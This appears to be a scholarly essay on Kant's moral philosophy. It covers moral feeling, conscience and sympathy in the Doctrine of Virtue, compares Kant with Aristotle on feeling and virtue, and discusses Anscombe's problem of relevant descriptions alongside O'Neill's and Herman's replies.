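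Kant adds that people become conscious of these predispositions only through their consciousness of the moral law. This seems contradictory, since the predispositions would then both precede the thought of duty and follow from it. Goy, in *Virtue and Sensibility*, resolves the problem by distinguishing a predisposition from the feeling it produces. A person has the predisposition all along, and the feeling arises once the thought of the law acts on it. Goy admits that Kant himself does not keep the two separate.

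Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant thinks that a decision leads to action only through some feeling, because the agent has to take an interest in the action or its effect. A feeling that comes before the thought of the law is "pathological", which for him means only that it comes from the senses, while one that follows the thought of the law is moral. For example, a woman who returns a lost wallet because she looks forward to the owner's thanks acts on a pathological feeling. If she first sees that she must return it and then feels uneasy at the idea of keeping it, her unease is a moral feeling.

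In his preface, Kant uses the same order of events against philosophers who say people do their duty for the satisfaction it brings. The woman can take satisfaction in having done her duty only if she already thought she had one, so the satisfaction cannot be what made returning the wallet her duty.

Kant says that nobody could have a duty to acquire moral feeling, because everyone already has it and awareness of any duty presupposes it. Someone who lacked moral feeling would not feel bound to acquire it when told that he ought to, because he would lack the capacity through which people feel that they must do something. The argument still allows a duty to cultivate moral feeling, since someone who has a little of it can recognise a duty to strengthen it. Kant suggests doing so by admiring its "inscrutable origin" and considering how reason can arouse it without help from the senses.

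A human being with no moral feeling at all would be "morally dead", Kant says, and his humanity would dissolve "into mere animality". Such a being could perhaps still reason well enough to work out that a maxim would fail as a universal law, much as one works out that a number isn't prime, yet feel no constraint as a result. This example goes slightly beyond what Kant writes, but it fits his view that moral feeling is "merely subjective" and "supplies no knowledge". For the same reason, he refuses to call this feeling a moral sense. He says people have no special sense for good and evil, any more than they have one for truth.

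For Kant, conscience is practical reason when it holds a person's duty up to him and acquits or condemns him. There can be no duty to acquire a conscience, because that would be a duty to recognise duties, which would mean nothing to someone who recognised none. Kant thinks that when people say a man has no conscience, they mean he pays no attention to it. If he really had none, he would never blame himself or give himself credit for doing right. Here too the duty is to cultivate what one has, partly by sharpening one's attention to "the voice of the internal judge". Goy wonders why conscience belongs on a list of feelings if it is a form of reason. She reports Jens Timmermann's suggestion that Kant includes it because he more or less identifies it with moral feeling, but she finds it hard to say how the two predispositions would then differ.

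The attention Kant mentions here is attention to a verdict on oneself. He even claims that conscience cannot err. A person may be wrong about whether something is her duty, but not about whether she has compared it with her practical reason to reach that judgement. This makes conscience a poor safeguard against overlooking things. John sits on the train with a clear conscience because he has never asked himself any question about the woman. Kant adds that people must "enlighten" their understanding of what their duties are, which would help someone who had never learned that one should give up one's seat, but John may already know that rule.

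The paragraph on love is the most obscure. Kant says that love is a matter of feeling and that nobody can love by willing it, so there is no duty to love. There is a duty to do good to people whether or not one loves them, and he remarks sadly that our species is not particularly lovable on closer acquaintance. He interprets the commandment to love one's neighbour as a command to do good to one's neighbour, and says that love will grow out of the practice. None of this explains why love should be a condition of having duties. Kolomý observes that Kant says people could not be aware of duties, or could not judge themselves by them, without the other three predispositions, but says nothing similar about love.

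The last of these feelings is respect for oneself. Kant denies that people have a duty of self-esteem, because "the law within" unavoidably forces them to respect their own being. He says this feeling is the basis of certain duties to oneself, and that a person must respect the law within himself to conceive of any duty at all.

### Two disputes about the list

Interpreters disagree about which kind of love Kant means. Dieter Schönecker, in *Kant on Menschenliebe as a Moral Predisposition of the Mind*, argues that it is delight (*amor complacentiae*), a pleasure that comes directly with the thought that something exists. Kant says that a duty to feel this pleasure is a contradiction, which fits what he says about all four predispositions. Goy objects that people can also take delight in themselves, so a predisposition to delight might be a predisposition to self-love. She prefers to take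 the phrase "love of one's neighbour" literally. On her account, when someone adopts a maxim of helping others because it passes the test of the moral law, and acts on it, the predisposition responds with a feeling of love. If this happens often enough, the feeling becomes part of the person's character.

Guyer identifies this love with sympathetic feeling. As Paytas reports his view, sympathy is the last step by which a commitment to duty produces a helpful act, so people without sympathy could not act on the duty to help. Guyer relies on Kant's distinction between the self as it is in itself, which chooses, and the self as it appears in experience, where the choice appears as a feeling. Paytas replies that people can help without sympathy. For example, someone might help a colleague start his car but feel no pity for him because he cheated to get a promotion. Kant also says that love follows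 from doing good, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people need love before they can do good.

Paytas's own solution is that the capacity for sympathy is a condition of the duty to give emotional support. He argues that people sometimes need such support, that nobody can give it without being able to feel sympathy, and that no one can have a duty to do the impossible. The argument is sound, but it makes love a condition of one duty among many, whereas Kant's heading concerns receptivity to duty in general. Goy and Schönecker at least try to explain what love has to do with duty as such, though neither explains why a person who couldn't love would be unable to grasp that she ought to pay her debts.

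The other dispute is over whether moral feeling and respect are the same. Kant identifies them in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:76) but lists them separately in section XII. Kolomý describes several readings. Guyer thinks that the respect of the *Critique* reappears as moral feeling, and that the fourth predisposition is a new feeling, self-respect. Allen Wood and Alejandro Vigo identify the respect of the *Critique* with the fourth predisposition and treat moral feeling as distinct. Ido Geiger distinguishes three feelings, and Goy seems to do the same. Kolomý thinks there is only one feeling.

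Kolomý's best evidence that moral feeling and respect are the same feeling is that Kant makes almost the same argument about both. Kant argues that we can have no duty to acquire either, because all awareness of duty depends on it. Kolomý also explains that Kant lists this one feeling under two headings because he is correcting earlier writers' accounts one by one, which had traced virtue to a moral sense, to conscience, to love of others or to self-esteem.

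Geiger objects that respect is for the law, while moral feeling concerns a particular action. Kolomý answers that people usually become aware of the law by asking whether they may do some particular thing, so one feeling can concern both. Vigo's objection is harder to meet. Respect always mixes pain with something positive, because the law frustrates our wishes but also commands our regard, whereas Kant defines moral feeling as pleasure *or* displeasure, depending on whether the action agrees with duty. Kolomý concedes that this objection is legitimate and suggests that the definition loosely echoes British moralists such as Francis Hutcheson, who, as Kant understood him, thought people recognise good and evil by a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. Having to take Kant's own definition lightly weakens Kolomý's position. Still, the repeated argument is hard to explain if the two feelings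 are unrelated, so Kolomý is probably right that they are at least very closely related.

The outcome of this dispute does not affect the argument from noticing. All four predispositions make people receptive to duty, but Kant describes none of them as a way of finding things out. Moral feeling and respect respond to the thought of the law, conscience to an action the agent has considered, and love, at least as he describes its growth, to good already done. Kant also thinks every human being has all four. John has them as much as Joan does, so having them cannot be what makes her notice the woman with the bags.

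### Sympathy as contagion and as choice

In sections 34 and 35 of the Doctrine of Virtue (6:456–458), Kant discusses the third of his duties of love, after beneficence and gratitude. He calls it *Teilnehmung*, which translators render as "sympathy" or "participation". He says that nature has given human beings a receptivity to other people's joy and sadness. His word for receptivity, *Empfänglichkeit*, also appears in the heading of section XII, where it refers to receptivity to concepts of duty.

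Kant distinguishes two forms of humanity. In the passive form, feelings spread among people who live near one another, as warmth or an infectious disease does. Kant calls this form unfree, since people don't choose to catch these feelings. The active form is free and rests on practical reason, and only this form is obligatory. In Mary Gregor's widely used translation, the active form is the capacity and will "to share in others' feelings". Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, thinks this wording makes the active form sound too much like the passive one. The German verb, *mitteilen*, mainly means to inform or communicate, and Kant writes of people doing it with "one another". Fahmy translates the phrase as the capacity and will "to communicate with each other in view of" one's feelings.

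In section 35, Kant claims that feeling sadness or joy with others is not in itself a duty, but taking an active part in their fate is. For that purpose, people have an indirect duty to cultivate and use their natural compassionate feelings. Kant concludes that they should seek out the places where the poor lack the most basic necessities rather than avoid them, and should not shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape painful feelings they may not be able to resist.

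Kant also admires a Stoic who wished for a friend he could rescue, but who said "what is it to me?" when rescue was impossible. Kant explains that there can be no duty to increase the ills in the world, and a helpless onlooker would increase them by suffering too.

### What the feelings are for

If nobody has a duty to feel sympathy, it is puzzling why people should cultivate it. Kant offers a reason at the end of section 35, where he calls sympathy one of the impulses nature gave us to do "what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish". On the obvious interpretation, sympathy gives people an added motive when their sense of duty is too weak. Paytas finds the same idea in Kant's *Anthropology* (7:253), which describes compassion as "a temporary surrogate of reason" that guides people until their reason is strong enough.

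Paytas reports Marcia Baron's objection that someone who looks for inclinations to help her do her duty seems to treat duty as an insufficient reason, and Kant regards the need for such help as an impurity of the will. But she may simply know her own weaknesses. A nurse who tends to lose patience by Friday can work on her sympathy on Monday without ever thinking that her patients' needs give her too little reason to be kind. Paytas defends the idea along similar lines. He then raises his own objection that sympathy would matter less as a person became more virtuous, though most of us think that even the best people should feel it. This may be a good reason to reject the view, but it is a weak reason to think that Kant didn't hold it, since he called sympathy a temporary surrogate.

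Baron proposes a different role for sympathy, which is to guide people in choosing whom to help and when. Kant's duty to help others leaves this choice open, so something besides duty has to guide it. Paytas answers with the example of the man and the laundry, in which the man chooses to help this neighbour on this occasion because he has let too many others pass. The reply works for that case, but it does not explain how a person chooses among several neighbours he notices at once.

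Some interpreters think that these feelings help people detect need. Nancy Sherman, whom Paytas quotes, says that people require such emotions "to know when and where" the ends of morality are appropriate. If Kant meant this, he had the beginnings of a theory of noticing, but this reading has the least direct support in his words. As Paytas says, Kant never explicitly calls sympathetic feeling a source of information. Interpreters infer that he thought it was one because that would explain why someone so wary of feeling as a motive still wanted people to cultivate it.

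Paytas also argues that feeling comes too late to detect anything. On this view, I feel sad for a friend because I already believe that he is in pain, and my sadness doesn't tell me what would help him. Kant's comparison with contagion suggests that feeling can sometimes come first. If moods spread like warmth, I might sit down to dinner with a family and feel tense before I realized that the parents were quarrelling, and the tension might make me look more closely. However, Kant defines sympathetic sadness as displeasure *at* another person's state, which seems to require some awareness of that state. The passive form of humanity could still alert people to trouble, though Kant does not say that it does.

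Fahmy offers a more plausible version, in which people learn from feeling over time. Suppose I would not mind criticism of my cooking, but I see a friend wince at a remark about hers and feel a sting on her behalf. People remember what they felt strongly about, so next time I may anticipate a hurt that I would not have felt myself. Fahmy connects this with another passage of the *Anthropology* (7:236), where Kant praises a quality he calls sensitivity. He says that a man who wants to spare his wife and children pain needs enough delicacy of feeling to judge what they can bear by their weaknesses and not by his own strength. The passage is sexist, but it is the clearest place where Kant says that feeling improves a person's judgement of others. Fahmy admits it is unclear whether he meant the duty to cultivate compassion to include this sensitivity.

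Hildebrand (2023), in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*, goes further and treats Kantian sympathy as mainly a kind of understanding. He thinks Kant owed more to Adam Smith, for whom sympathy involved imagining oneself in another's position, than to David Hume, for whom it was closer to catching another's feeling. On this reading, sympathy informs people about others' well-being, and feeling might help but is not necessary. Hildebrand takes the visits to sickrooms and prisons as a way to see human suffering honestly. He thinks it would be odd, and perhaps condescending, to go merely to display concern.

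The wording only partly supports him. Visitors to a debtors' prison do learn things, but Kant tells them not to run away from painful feeling. Kant goes straight from the duty to cultivate compassionate feelings to the duty to seek out these places ("It is therefore a duty"), so the visits must have something to do with cultivating feeling. If Kant only wanted people to be informed, a reliable report on prison conditions would sometimes do just as well.

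Fahmy thinks all these interpretations miss the main point, because they treat sympathy only as a means to beneficence. On her reading of section 35, active participation in other people's fate is itself the duty, and we cultivate feeling in order to fulfill it. Participation means engaging with people and letting them know one shares their joy or sorrow, for example by talking to them or going to the funeral of a friend's relative whom one never met. Unlike beneficence, it doesn't take money, and nobody can do it anonymously. She adds that Kant names malicious joy at others' misfortune as its direct opposite (6:459–460), and contrasts that vice with a line from the Roman playwright Terence, "whatever befalls a human being concerns me too".

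Schönecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung* ("Sympathy as practical participation"), supports her with a close analysis of the German. He traces the standard interpretation to Johann Tieftrunk's commentary of 1798 and argues that it confuses two duties. The "conditional" or "indirect" duty concerns the use and cultivation of feeling, while participation is a duty in its own right, as beneficence is. But Schönecker keeps part of the first interpretation. He thinks the natural feelings serve to get people to participate when their moral motivation falls short, so he can read Kant's remark about "what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish" literally.

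Hildebrand argues against Fahmy that if expressing sympathy had value in itself, Kant should have wanted the Stoic to sit with the friend he could not save. Instead, Kant seems to approve of the Stoic's turning away. Fahmy could reply that Kant is rejecting only the passive kind of suffering, which would leave the Stoic free to keep his friend company without falling into despair. That is consistent with the text, though it is striking that Kant does not mention the possibility. On the structure of the duties, however, Fahmy and Schönecker have the better case, because Kant explicitly says in section 35 that active participation is a duty.

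Paytas shifts attention from the person who helps to the person who needs help. A woman whose husband had died in an accident would be grateful if a neighbour who felt nothing brought her a hot meal out of duty. But if everyone who came to see her felt nothing, she would remain alone with her grief, however many meals they brought. Paytas argues that duty can make people try to help, but that some help succeeds only if they feel sympathy. He takes such help to be what duty alone "might not accomplish".

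Paytas has some good evidence. When Kant argues in the *Groundwork* that nobody could will a world without mutual help, he says that such a person would sometimes need the "love and sympathy of others" (4:423). Paytas also notes that Kant calls the duty in section 34 a duty of *humanity* because it regards the human being "not merely as a rational being" but as an animal with reason. Paytas takes this to mean the person who needs comfort. But Kant has just said that nature made human beings receptive to one another's feelings, so he may equally well mean the person who gives it. And when he calls sympathy an "impulse" to do what duty might not accomplish, he seems to mean that it gets people to act, not that it makes their help work better. Paytas is right about grief, and Kant could accept everything he says about it, but these sentences are more naturally read as being about motives.

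### What Kant says about noticing

Together, the two sections describe a duty to take part in other people's lives, with natural feeling to support it when the sense of duty is weak. They only outline a theory of noticing. Kant never explains how a visitor to a sickroom picks out what matters there. He offers nothing like Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience, and he thought that rules could not teach people judgement.

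Kant does see that people arrange not to notice others' need. A man who takes the long way home to avoid the debtors' prison never has to consider whether to help the prisoners, and he can go on believing that he helps whenever he sees someone in need. Kant also understood that the man stays away because he would feel too much. His sympathy is therefore part of what keeps him ignorant. This complicates the claim that noticing depends on feeling, since a feeling, or the fear of one, steers him away from facts he ought to face.

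Kant thinks that someone who knows she tends to avoid such places can remedy this by resolving to go, whatever she feels like doing that day. In this respect he supports the defenders of reasoning, who say that people can shape over months what they cannot control at a given moment. Fahmy adds that a visitor who finds that she feels nothing in the sickroom should ask herself why, and consider whether resentment, envy or indifference is getting in the way. If she notices that a feeling is absent, its absence can show her where she may be missing something.

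The remedy works best when people in need are in a known place. In Kant's day, anyone could find out where the debtors' prison was and decide to visit it. The remedy is less useful to John, who has not avoided the woman on the subway and is already only a few feet from her.

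## Where Aristotle and Kant agree and where they part

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant twice attacks Aristotle's idea that virtue is a mean between two vices (6:404 and 6:432). He says that people who manage their money well differ from misers and spendthrifts in the maxims they act on, not merely in how much they spend. McAleer (2005), in *Kant and Aristotle on the Difficulty of Moral Knowledge*, replies that Aristotle thinks much the same. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the vulgar person spends lavishly to show off his wealth, while the magnificent person spends for the sake of the noble (*to kalon*, also translated "the fine"). In Book III, soldiers who stand as firm as anyone, but only to escape penalties and reproaches, lack true courage. Both philosophers therefore judge an action by how the agent chose it.

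They also agree that applying moral principles takes judgement. In the preface to the *Groundwork* (4:389), Kant says that moral laws require "a judgment sharpened by experience", partly to tell which cases they apply to. Aristotle has principles too, such as that people should generally repay a loan before doing a friend a favour, unless the favour is exceptionally noble or necessary (1165a). According to McAleer, both theories use judgement to pick out what matters in a situation, but only Aristotle also relies on it for the verdict. For Kant, Joan can use judgement to see that the woman with the bags is someone she could help, but she knows from the moral law that she has a duty to help people at all.

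Finally, both think people should cultivate their feelings, but they mean slightly different things by this. In *Practical Reason and Moral Psychology in Aristotle and Kant*, Murphy (2001) distinguishes developing a power, for whatever purpose, from forming it into a virtue or a vice. Aristotle wants people to form their anger and pity into virtues, while Kant wants them to keep their sympathy strong enough for reason to use.

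### Korsgaard on action and pleasure

Aristotle and Kant disagree about how much it matters whether a person enjoys doing what is right. But Christine Korsgaard (1996/2008) argues in *From Duty and for the Sake of the Noble* that they agree about what makes an action good.

Korsgaard's argument depends on a distinction between acts and actions. An action includes both an act, such as giving up a seat, and the end it serves, such as letting a tired woman rest. If Joan gave up her seat to impress her date or to be nearer the door, she would perform the same act but a different action. Korsgaard thinks that, for both Aristotle and Kant, people choose whole actions, and that these, rather than mere acts, have moral value. A good action has a value of its own, which inspires people to do it "from duty", in Kant's terms, or "for the sake of the noble", in Aristotle's. On this reading, if Joan acts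 from duty, she need not be thinking about duty instead of the woman, because her purpose is still to let the woman rest.

Murphy finds the parallel incomplete. He accepts that acting for the sake of the noble is not a judgement about usefulness, but says that Aristotle, unlike Kant, sees no problem with doing what is noble *also* because it is useful or pleasant. In the *Politics*, for example, Aristotle advises a tyrant to govern like a king because his rule will then be both nobler and happier. If Joan gets up partly because she likes being thanked, Aristotle has no reason to object, while Kant would ask whether duty alone would have been enough. This objection does not refute Korsgaard's account of action, but it shows that people can agree about the structure of a good action and still disagree about how pure its motive must be.

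Korsgaard traces the dispute about enjoyment to a dispute about pleasure. Aristotle takes pleasure to be a perception of the good, whereas Kant takes it to be mere feeling. Suppose I like liquorice. On Kant's view, my liking shows only how liquorice suits me, not whether it is worth having. If Aristotle is right, to enjoy something is already to have it appear good, and that appearance can be true or false. Other feelings work in a similar way. Stephen Leighton, whom Murphy quotes, says that for Aristotle being angry *involves* seeing something as an insult rather than *making* us see it as one. On this view, we can ask whether a feeling is accurate. On Kant's view, feelings are neither accurate nor inaccurate, and reason has to assess from outside whether to act on them.

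It may seem puzzling that reason should pay any attention to feelings of this kind. Some recent Kantians conclude that a person's desires must already be exercises of her reason. *The Kantian's Desire* (Pendlebury 2025) offers another solution on Kant's behalf. Every rational being with needs has her own happiness as an end, and happiness consists in satisfying one's inclinations in some organised way over a lifetime. An inclination therefore counts in deliberation even though it does not come from reason, and the moral law limits which inclinations a person may satisfy. So if Joan would like to help the woman, her wish counts for something, much as a wish for coffee would. But it does not show her that the woman's comfort matters. For that she needs the moral law, which requires her to include other people's happiness among her ends.

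This contrast between reason and feeling is controversial. In *Kant and Psychological Monism*, Merritt questions the common assumption, which Korsgaard shares, that Kant followed Plato and Aristotle in dividing the soul into rational and non-rational parts.

Korsgaard treats the disagreement over pleasure as a matter of psychology that makes no great difference to ethical theory. If Joan could learn by reasoning everything she learns through pleasure and distress, Korsgaard would be right, because the dispute would concern only how human minds happen to work. But if people need the right feelings to recognize some reasons, then feeling affects what a person can know about how she ought to act, and an ethical theory has to take account of that.

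### Sherman's rapprochement and her critics

In *Making a Necessity of Virtue*, Nancy Sherman (1997) tries to bring Aristotle's and Kant's views of feeling closer together. She argues that Kant's idea of virtue bears traces of the Aristotelian and Stoic traditions, and that his account of human nature puts him in a "surprising alliance" with Aristotle. On her view, emotions can make people sensitive to what matters in a situation, and she calls some of them "receptivities", in the sense of openness to the situation. Murphy reports that she thinks emotions might inform people about the world and themselves in Kant's theory too.

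Sherman is more cautious about perception. In the chapter *Aristotelian Particularism* (1997), she starts from the traditional contrast between Aristotle's reliance on perception and Kant's general procedure, then looks for common ground in a chapter on Kant. She also warns that "rapprochement can be dangerous" when it hides important differences, and complains of a "rush to mutual accommodation" among interpreters. Murphy quotes this warning with approval but thinks she sometimes fails to heed it.

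Nicholas White (2000) makes the most detailed criticism in *Making a necessity of Virtue (Book Review)*, objecting that Sherman never explains what she means by "emotion". She says that emotions are not simply feelings, but elsewhere uses the two words interchangeably, and she does not distinguish a lasting emotional state from a reaction to a particular event. Kant's vocabulary makes this problem worse because it has no obvious equivalent of the modern English word, as Eran points out in *Kant's Theory of Emotion*. Kant associates some of what we call emotions with pleasure and displeasure, and some with desire.

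White also objects that Sherman treats emotions as a single class. Compassion might help Joan notice that the woman is struggling, but envy of the expensive things in her bags probably would not. Kant does want people to cultivate feelings that counteract the ones that keep them from doing their duty or even being aware of it. As White says, this gives people a reason to cultivate *some* emotions, but only as means. Sherman grants that for Kant their value is "always conditional, supporting rather than grounding morality", but she argues that because he does more than tolerate emotions, he must count them as part of human perfection. White rightly calls this a false contrast, since a person can value something as a tool without thinking it part of what makes her good.

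White is less convincing when he doubts that Kant regards respect as a feeling at all, since the footnote in the *Groundwork* contradicts him. But the footnote does not help Sherman much, because Joan owes respect for persons as such equally to everyone on the train, so it would not help her identify who needs a seat.

Sherman finds Kant's view of emotions as mere sensations implausible and says it undercuts the roles Kant gives them in moral life. Murphy answers that emotions can support moral action without informing it, provided they are not part of virtue. For instance, a marching song can keep soldiers going even if it contains no directions.

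White complains that it is often hard to tell whether Sherman is describing Kant, describing what a Kantian could say, or saying what any good ethical theory should include. Sherman's case goes beyond the evidence if it is meant as an account of Kant, since that evidence consists mainly of a few remarks like the one in the *Anthropology* about delicacy of feeling. It is more promising as advice to Kantians. Someone who tests her maxims can also treat a pang of compassion as a sign that she should look more closely, so long as she doesn't treat it as proof that she ought to help.

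### Whether trained feeling reveals reasons

Suppose Joan notices the woman and feels uneasy, but reasons that the woman will probably get off at the next stop, so she need not stand. She still feels uneasy. If a well-trained feeling can reveal reasons, her uneasiness is evidence that she has missed something, and she should look again. She might then see that the woman has sat down on one of her bags. But if feelings only prepare people to act on reasons they already have, Joan's uneasiness is just left over from her first impulse to get up. She may still choose to check her reasoning, but the feeling gives her no special reason to.

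Aristotle and Kant agree that Joan shouldn't just trust her feelings. Aristotle thinks pleasure misleads most people, and Joan may feel a stronger pang for a healthy young man who reminds her of her brother. To guard against this, Aristotle relies mostly on years of training, which should make such pangs rarer, while Kant relies on Joan asking whether the young man needs her seat. Training is more useful when there is no time to ask, but people who were poorly trained benefit more from asking.

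### Whether a reluctant helper is less good

Suppose that Paul, who was too tired to get up, forces himself to do so, while Joan would have got up gladly. Aristotle would call Paul continent, because he has contrary desires but masters them, and would rank him below Joan, whose desires agree with her reason (1102b). Kant defines virtue as strength in overcoming such obstacles. McAleer therefore equates Kant's virtue with Aristotle's continence, and Aristotle's virtue with what Kant calls holiness, which Kant thinks no human being can attain.

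Kant has a moral reason for setting the standard here. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:84–85), he warns that people who believe in the spontaneous goodness of their own hearts become conceited and forget that they are under an obligation. Joan might be so sure of her kindness that she never wonders whom she overlooks.

But Kant does not admire reluctance for its own sake. McAleer quotes Kant's remark, in his book on religion, that a heart happy in doing its duty is a sign of genuine virtue. Nor does Aristotle expect good actions to be painless; he says that wounds hurt a brave person too (1117b). Both could therefore judge Paul's struggle by its cause. If he struggles because his legs ache, his reluctance is little evidence of his character. If he resents having to help a stranger, Aristotle has good reason to think less of him, because the woman's need still strikes Paul as a nuisance.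 He may also be slower to notice such a need next time. Kant could agree that Paul needs to work on his feelings and still insist that his effort tonight deserves esteem.

### Whether reason has a standard that does not depend on upbringing

Kant's main complaint about the mean is that Aristotle gives no rule for finding it. "Who will specify for me this mean between the two extremes?" he asks (6:404n). Aristotle's answer is the practically wise person. McAleer calls this an internal standard, because applying it takes a kind of insight that not everyone has. He compares it to the rule that a thing is beautiful if a true judge of beauty finds it so, which is of little use to someone with no taste and no such judge to consult. Anyone who understands an external standard can apply it. One example is the rule that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.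 Kant wants an external standard for morality, so that even "the most common and unpracticed understanding" can tell what to do (5:36).

McAleer supports this demand with an argument from fairness, though he does not find it stated outright in Kant. It would be unjust to blame people for breaking a requirement they could not have known about. American courts apply a similar principle when they strike down criminal laws too vague for an ordinary person to follow. If John's parents never taught him to consider strangers, Aristotle may have to say that John cannot see what he ought to do, whereas Kant can say that John need only test his maxim.

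John's maxim passes the test because it leaves out the woman. Kant's standard for judging a maxim is external, but the maxim depends on what a person has noticed, and for that Kant relies on judgement sharpened by experience. Some people have much more of this judgement than others, so the unfairness Kant wanted to avoid returns before the test is applied. McAleer adds that the complaint about unfairness is much weaker if moral knowledge really is hard to acquire, since it is more important for a theory to be true than fair.

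Kant could reply that John has done nothing blameworthy. Exact guidance matters most for duties such as keeping promises, which it is always wrong to neglect. The duty to help others is looser, and failing to help on one occasion is blameworthy only if a person has made it his principle not to help. Kant also mocks the "fantastically virtuous" person who treats nothing as morally indifferent (6:409), and he would not want John to search every carriage for people in need. For Aristotle, by contrast, there are many ways to miss the mark and only one way to hit it (1106b), so John's oversight is a failure, even if a small one.

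This reply works for one journey, but John could overlook people every day for years without adopting a principle of not helping. A Kantian should say that he has then failed to make other people's happiness his end, just as someone who never opens a Greek book does not really mean to learn Greek. John can follow that argument whatever his upbringing, which is an advantage of Kant's standard, but he still needs some reason to suspect that he has been overlooking anyone.

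## Can rules tell us which features matter?

A rule might give John the reason he lacks. If he had learned to check, on boarding a train, whether anyone nearby was struggling, he would not need to suspect that he was overlooking people. John can apply Kant's test of maxims only to a maxim he already has, so the test is not a rule of this kind. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe turned this point into an objection. Any action can be truly described in many ways, and the result of the test can depend on which description the agent puts into his maxim. Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions.

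### One act, two maxims

*Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (O'Neill 2004) retells Anscombe's best-known example, from *Intention* (1957). By moving his arm up and down, a man is pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. If we set aside the war crimes and assume he works the pump for wages, he could have either of these maxims.

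1. When my employer pays me to fill the cistern, I will work the pump, in order to earn my wages.
2. When my employer pays me to fill the cistern, I will work the pump even though the water will kill the people who drink it, in order to earn my wages.

Kant's test has two stages. The man asks whether there could be a world in which everyone acted on his maxim, and then whether he could will to live in that world while keeping his own purposes. The first maxim passes both stages, because a world in which hired hands fill cisterns is much like ours, and he could go on earning his living there.

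A world in which everyone acted on the second maxim is also conceivable, but he could not will to live in it. He wants the wages to live on, and in that world anyone might kill him for a day's pay. He also has to be alive to pursue anything else he wants. Kantians disagree about exactly how the test rules out killing, but hardly any of them would say this maxim passes.

The man moves his arm the same way in both cases. The results differ only because the second maxim mentions the people who drink the water, and the test does not require him to mention them. If we put the war criminals back into the example, he could write a third maxim about stopping men who are murdering others, and the verdict might change again. Anscombe concluded that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She complained that it never occurred to Kant that anyone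 could relevantly describe a lie as anything but a lie, and she made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill's treatment of murder and theft.

A Kantian has a quick answer if the man knows about the poison. A maxim is the principle a person really acts on, which may be less flattering than the one he states. If the man keeps pumping knowing that people will die, he has accepted their deaths for the sake of his wages, and he deceives himself if he leaves those deaths out of his maxim.

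But perhaps he doesn't know the water is bad. If nobody could have told, few people would blame him. But suppose he has seen dead birds beside the cistern every morning this week and thought nothing of it. Like John, he has failed to take in something in front of him, though the consequences are far worse. He is sincere about the first maxim, and it passes because of that failure, so the quick answer does not help here.

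### O'Neill's reply

O'Neill first argues that the problem is not specific to Kant. Anyone who judges actions under descriptions, including Aristotelians, has to decide which descriptions matter. The only exceptions would be extreme particularists who claim to judge actions without describing them. Anscombe thought that moral philosophy needed an adequate "philosophy of psychology", meaning an account of action, intention, wanting and similar topics, such as Aristotle had. As O'Neill says, it is not enough to assert that such an account would solve the problem. In *Intention*, Anscombe suggests choosing the description that would immediately come to mind if someone who couldn't see asked what was going on. O'Neill objects that several descriptions might come to mind, or the wrong one. At the villa, for example, most people would say that a man was pumping water.

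This shows that everyone has the problem, but it doesn't solve it. According to a review of O'Neill's book *From Principles to Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her own solution starts from the difference between judging an action and deciding on one. Anscombe's puzzle arises for a spectator who wonders how to describe an action in front of him. An agent who is still deciding what to do has principles and must find an action that lives up to them, which O'Neill calls "enacting" them.

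The agent also has more than one principle at a time. In one of O'Neill's examples, someone has to break bad news honestly, without undermining the listener's confidence, and without so many euphemisms that the message is lost. None of these requirements determines her exact words, but together they rule out most of what she might have said.

The same idea helps the man at the pump. If he has a principle of not injuring people, as well as one of doing the work he is paid for, he can ask whether what he is about to do will injure anyone, instead of going through an endless list of true descriptions of it. His principles supply some of the descriptions worth checking, and Anscombe overlooks this in her objection. But he cannot learn from a principle of not injuring people that dead birds can be a sign of poison, and having the principle will not lead him to look into the matter today if he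 has never thought of it before.

O'Neill treats noticing as important but separate from practical judgement, as her remark about bullying showed. She thinks philosophers who emphasise the "reading" of situations encourage a "moral connoisseurship" better suited to spectators than to agents. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that people also read situations in order to act. Someone with bad news to break will consider how well the listener understands gentle hints. She may imagine saying the words and ask whether she would sound tactful. She looks at the scene as a spectator would, but she does so to decide what to say.

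Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, raises a different objection to O'Neill, who holds that practical judgement deals with types of action, such as telling a lie, because no particular action exists until someone has performed it. Dunn replies that, for Kant, judgement must find a particular action that falls under an approved type. If I have concluded that I should visit a sick friend, I still have to decide whether to go today, how long to stay and whether to bring food. I need to know how tired she is, and no principle of friendship contains that information. If the reviewer and Dunn are right, as they seem to be, attention to particulars continues throughout deliberation.

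### Herman's rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman agrees with Anscombe that Kant's test is not enough by itself. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (the title of both a 1985 article and a 1993 book), she argues that agents must understand their actions in moral terms before they can use the test. They do this using what she calls rules of moral salience, which draw attention to facts such as that someone will get hurt, that a statement is false, or that a thing belongs to somebody else.

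In passages that O'Neill quotes, Herman says that children do not learn these rules as bits of information about the world, or as guidance for particular activities. For example, a boy who grabs a toy hears "that's hers", and when he knocks another child over, someone says "look, he's crying". Nobody has stated a rule, but after enough of this he notices ownership and tears without prompting. Herman says that people who have absorbed such rules well are alert to "moral danger".

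The rules mark actions that a person should not take without a moral justification. They are not duties, since they do not settle whether she has one. Suppose that a frightened patient asks a nurse whether the injection will hurt, and the nurse thinks of saying "you won't feel a thing". Because of her upbringing, she sees that this would be a lie and cannot regard it as merely a soothing remark, so her maxim has to mention deceiving the patient. She still needs the test to determine whether she may deceive him.

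The rules have to come first because they give the nurse the terms in which she writes her maxim. She couldn't derive the rules from the test, since she needs a maxim to apply the test, and without the rules she would have no terms in which to write one.

O'Neill wonders how much is left to decide by the test once the rules have identified the features that matter. A good deal is left in the nurse's case, since people disagree about whether kind lies are permissible, but very little is left in other cases. For example, once the man at the pump describes what he is doing as killing people for wages, he hardly needs to ask whether everyone could do the same.

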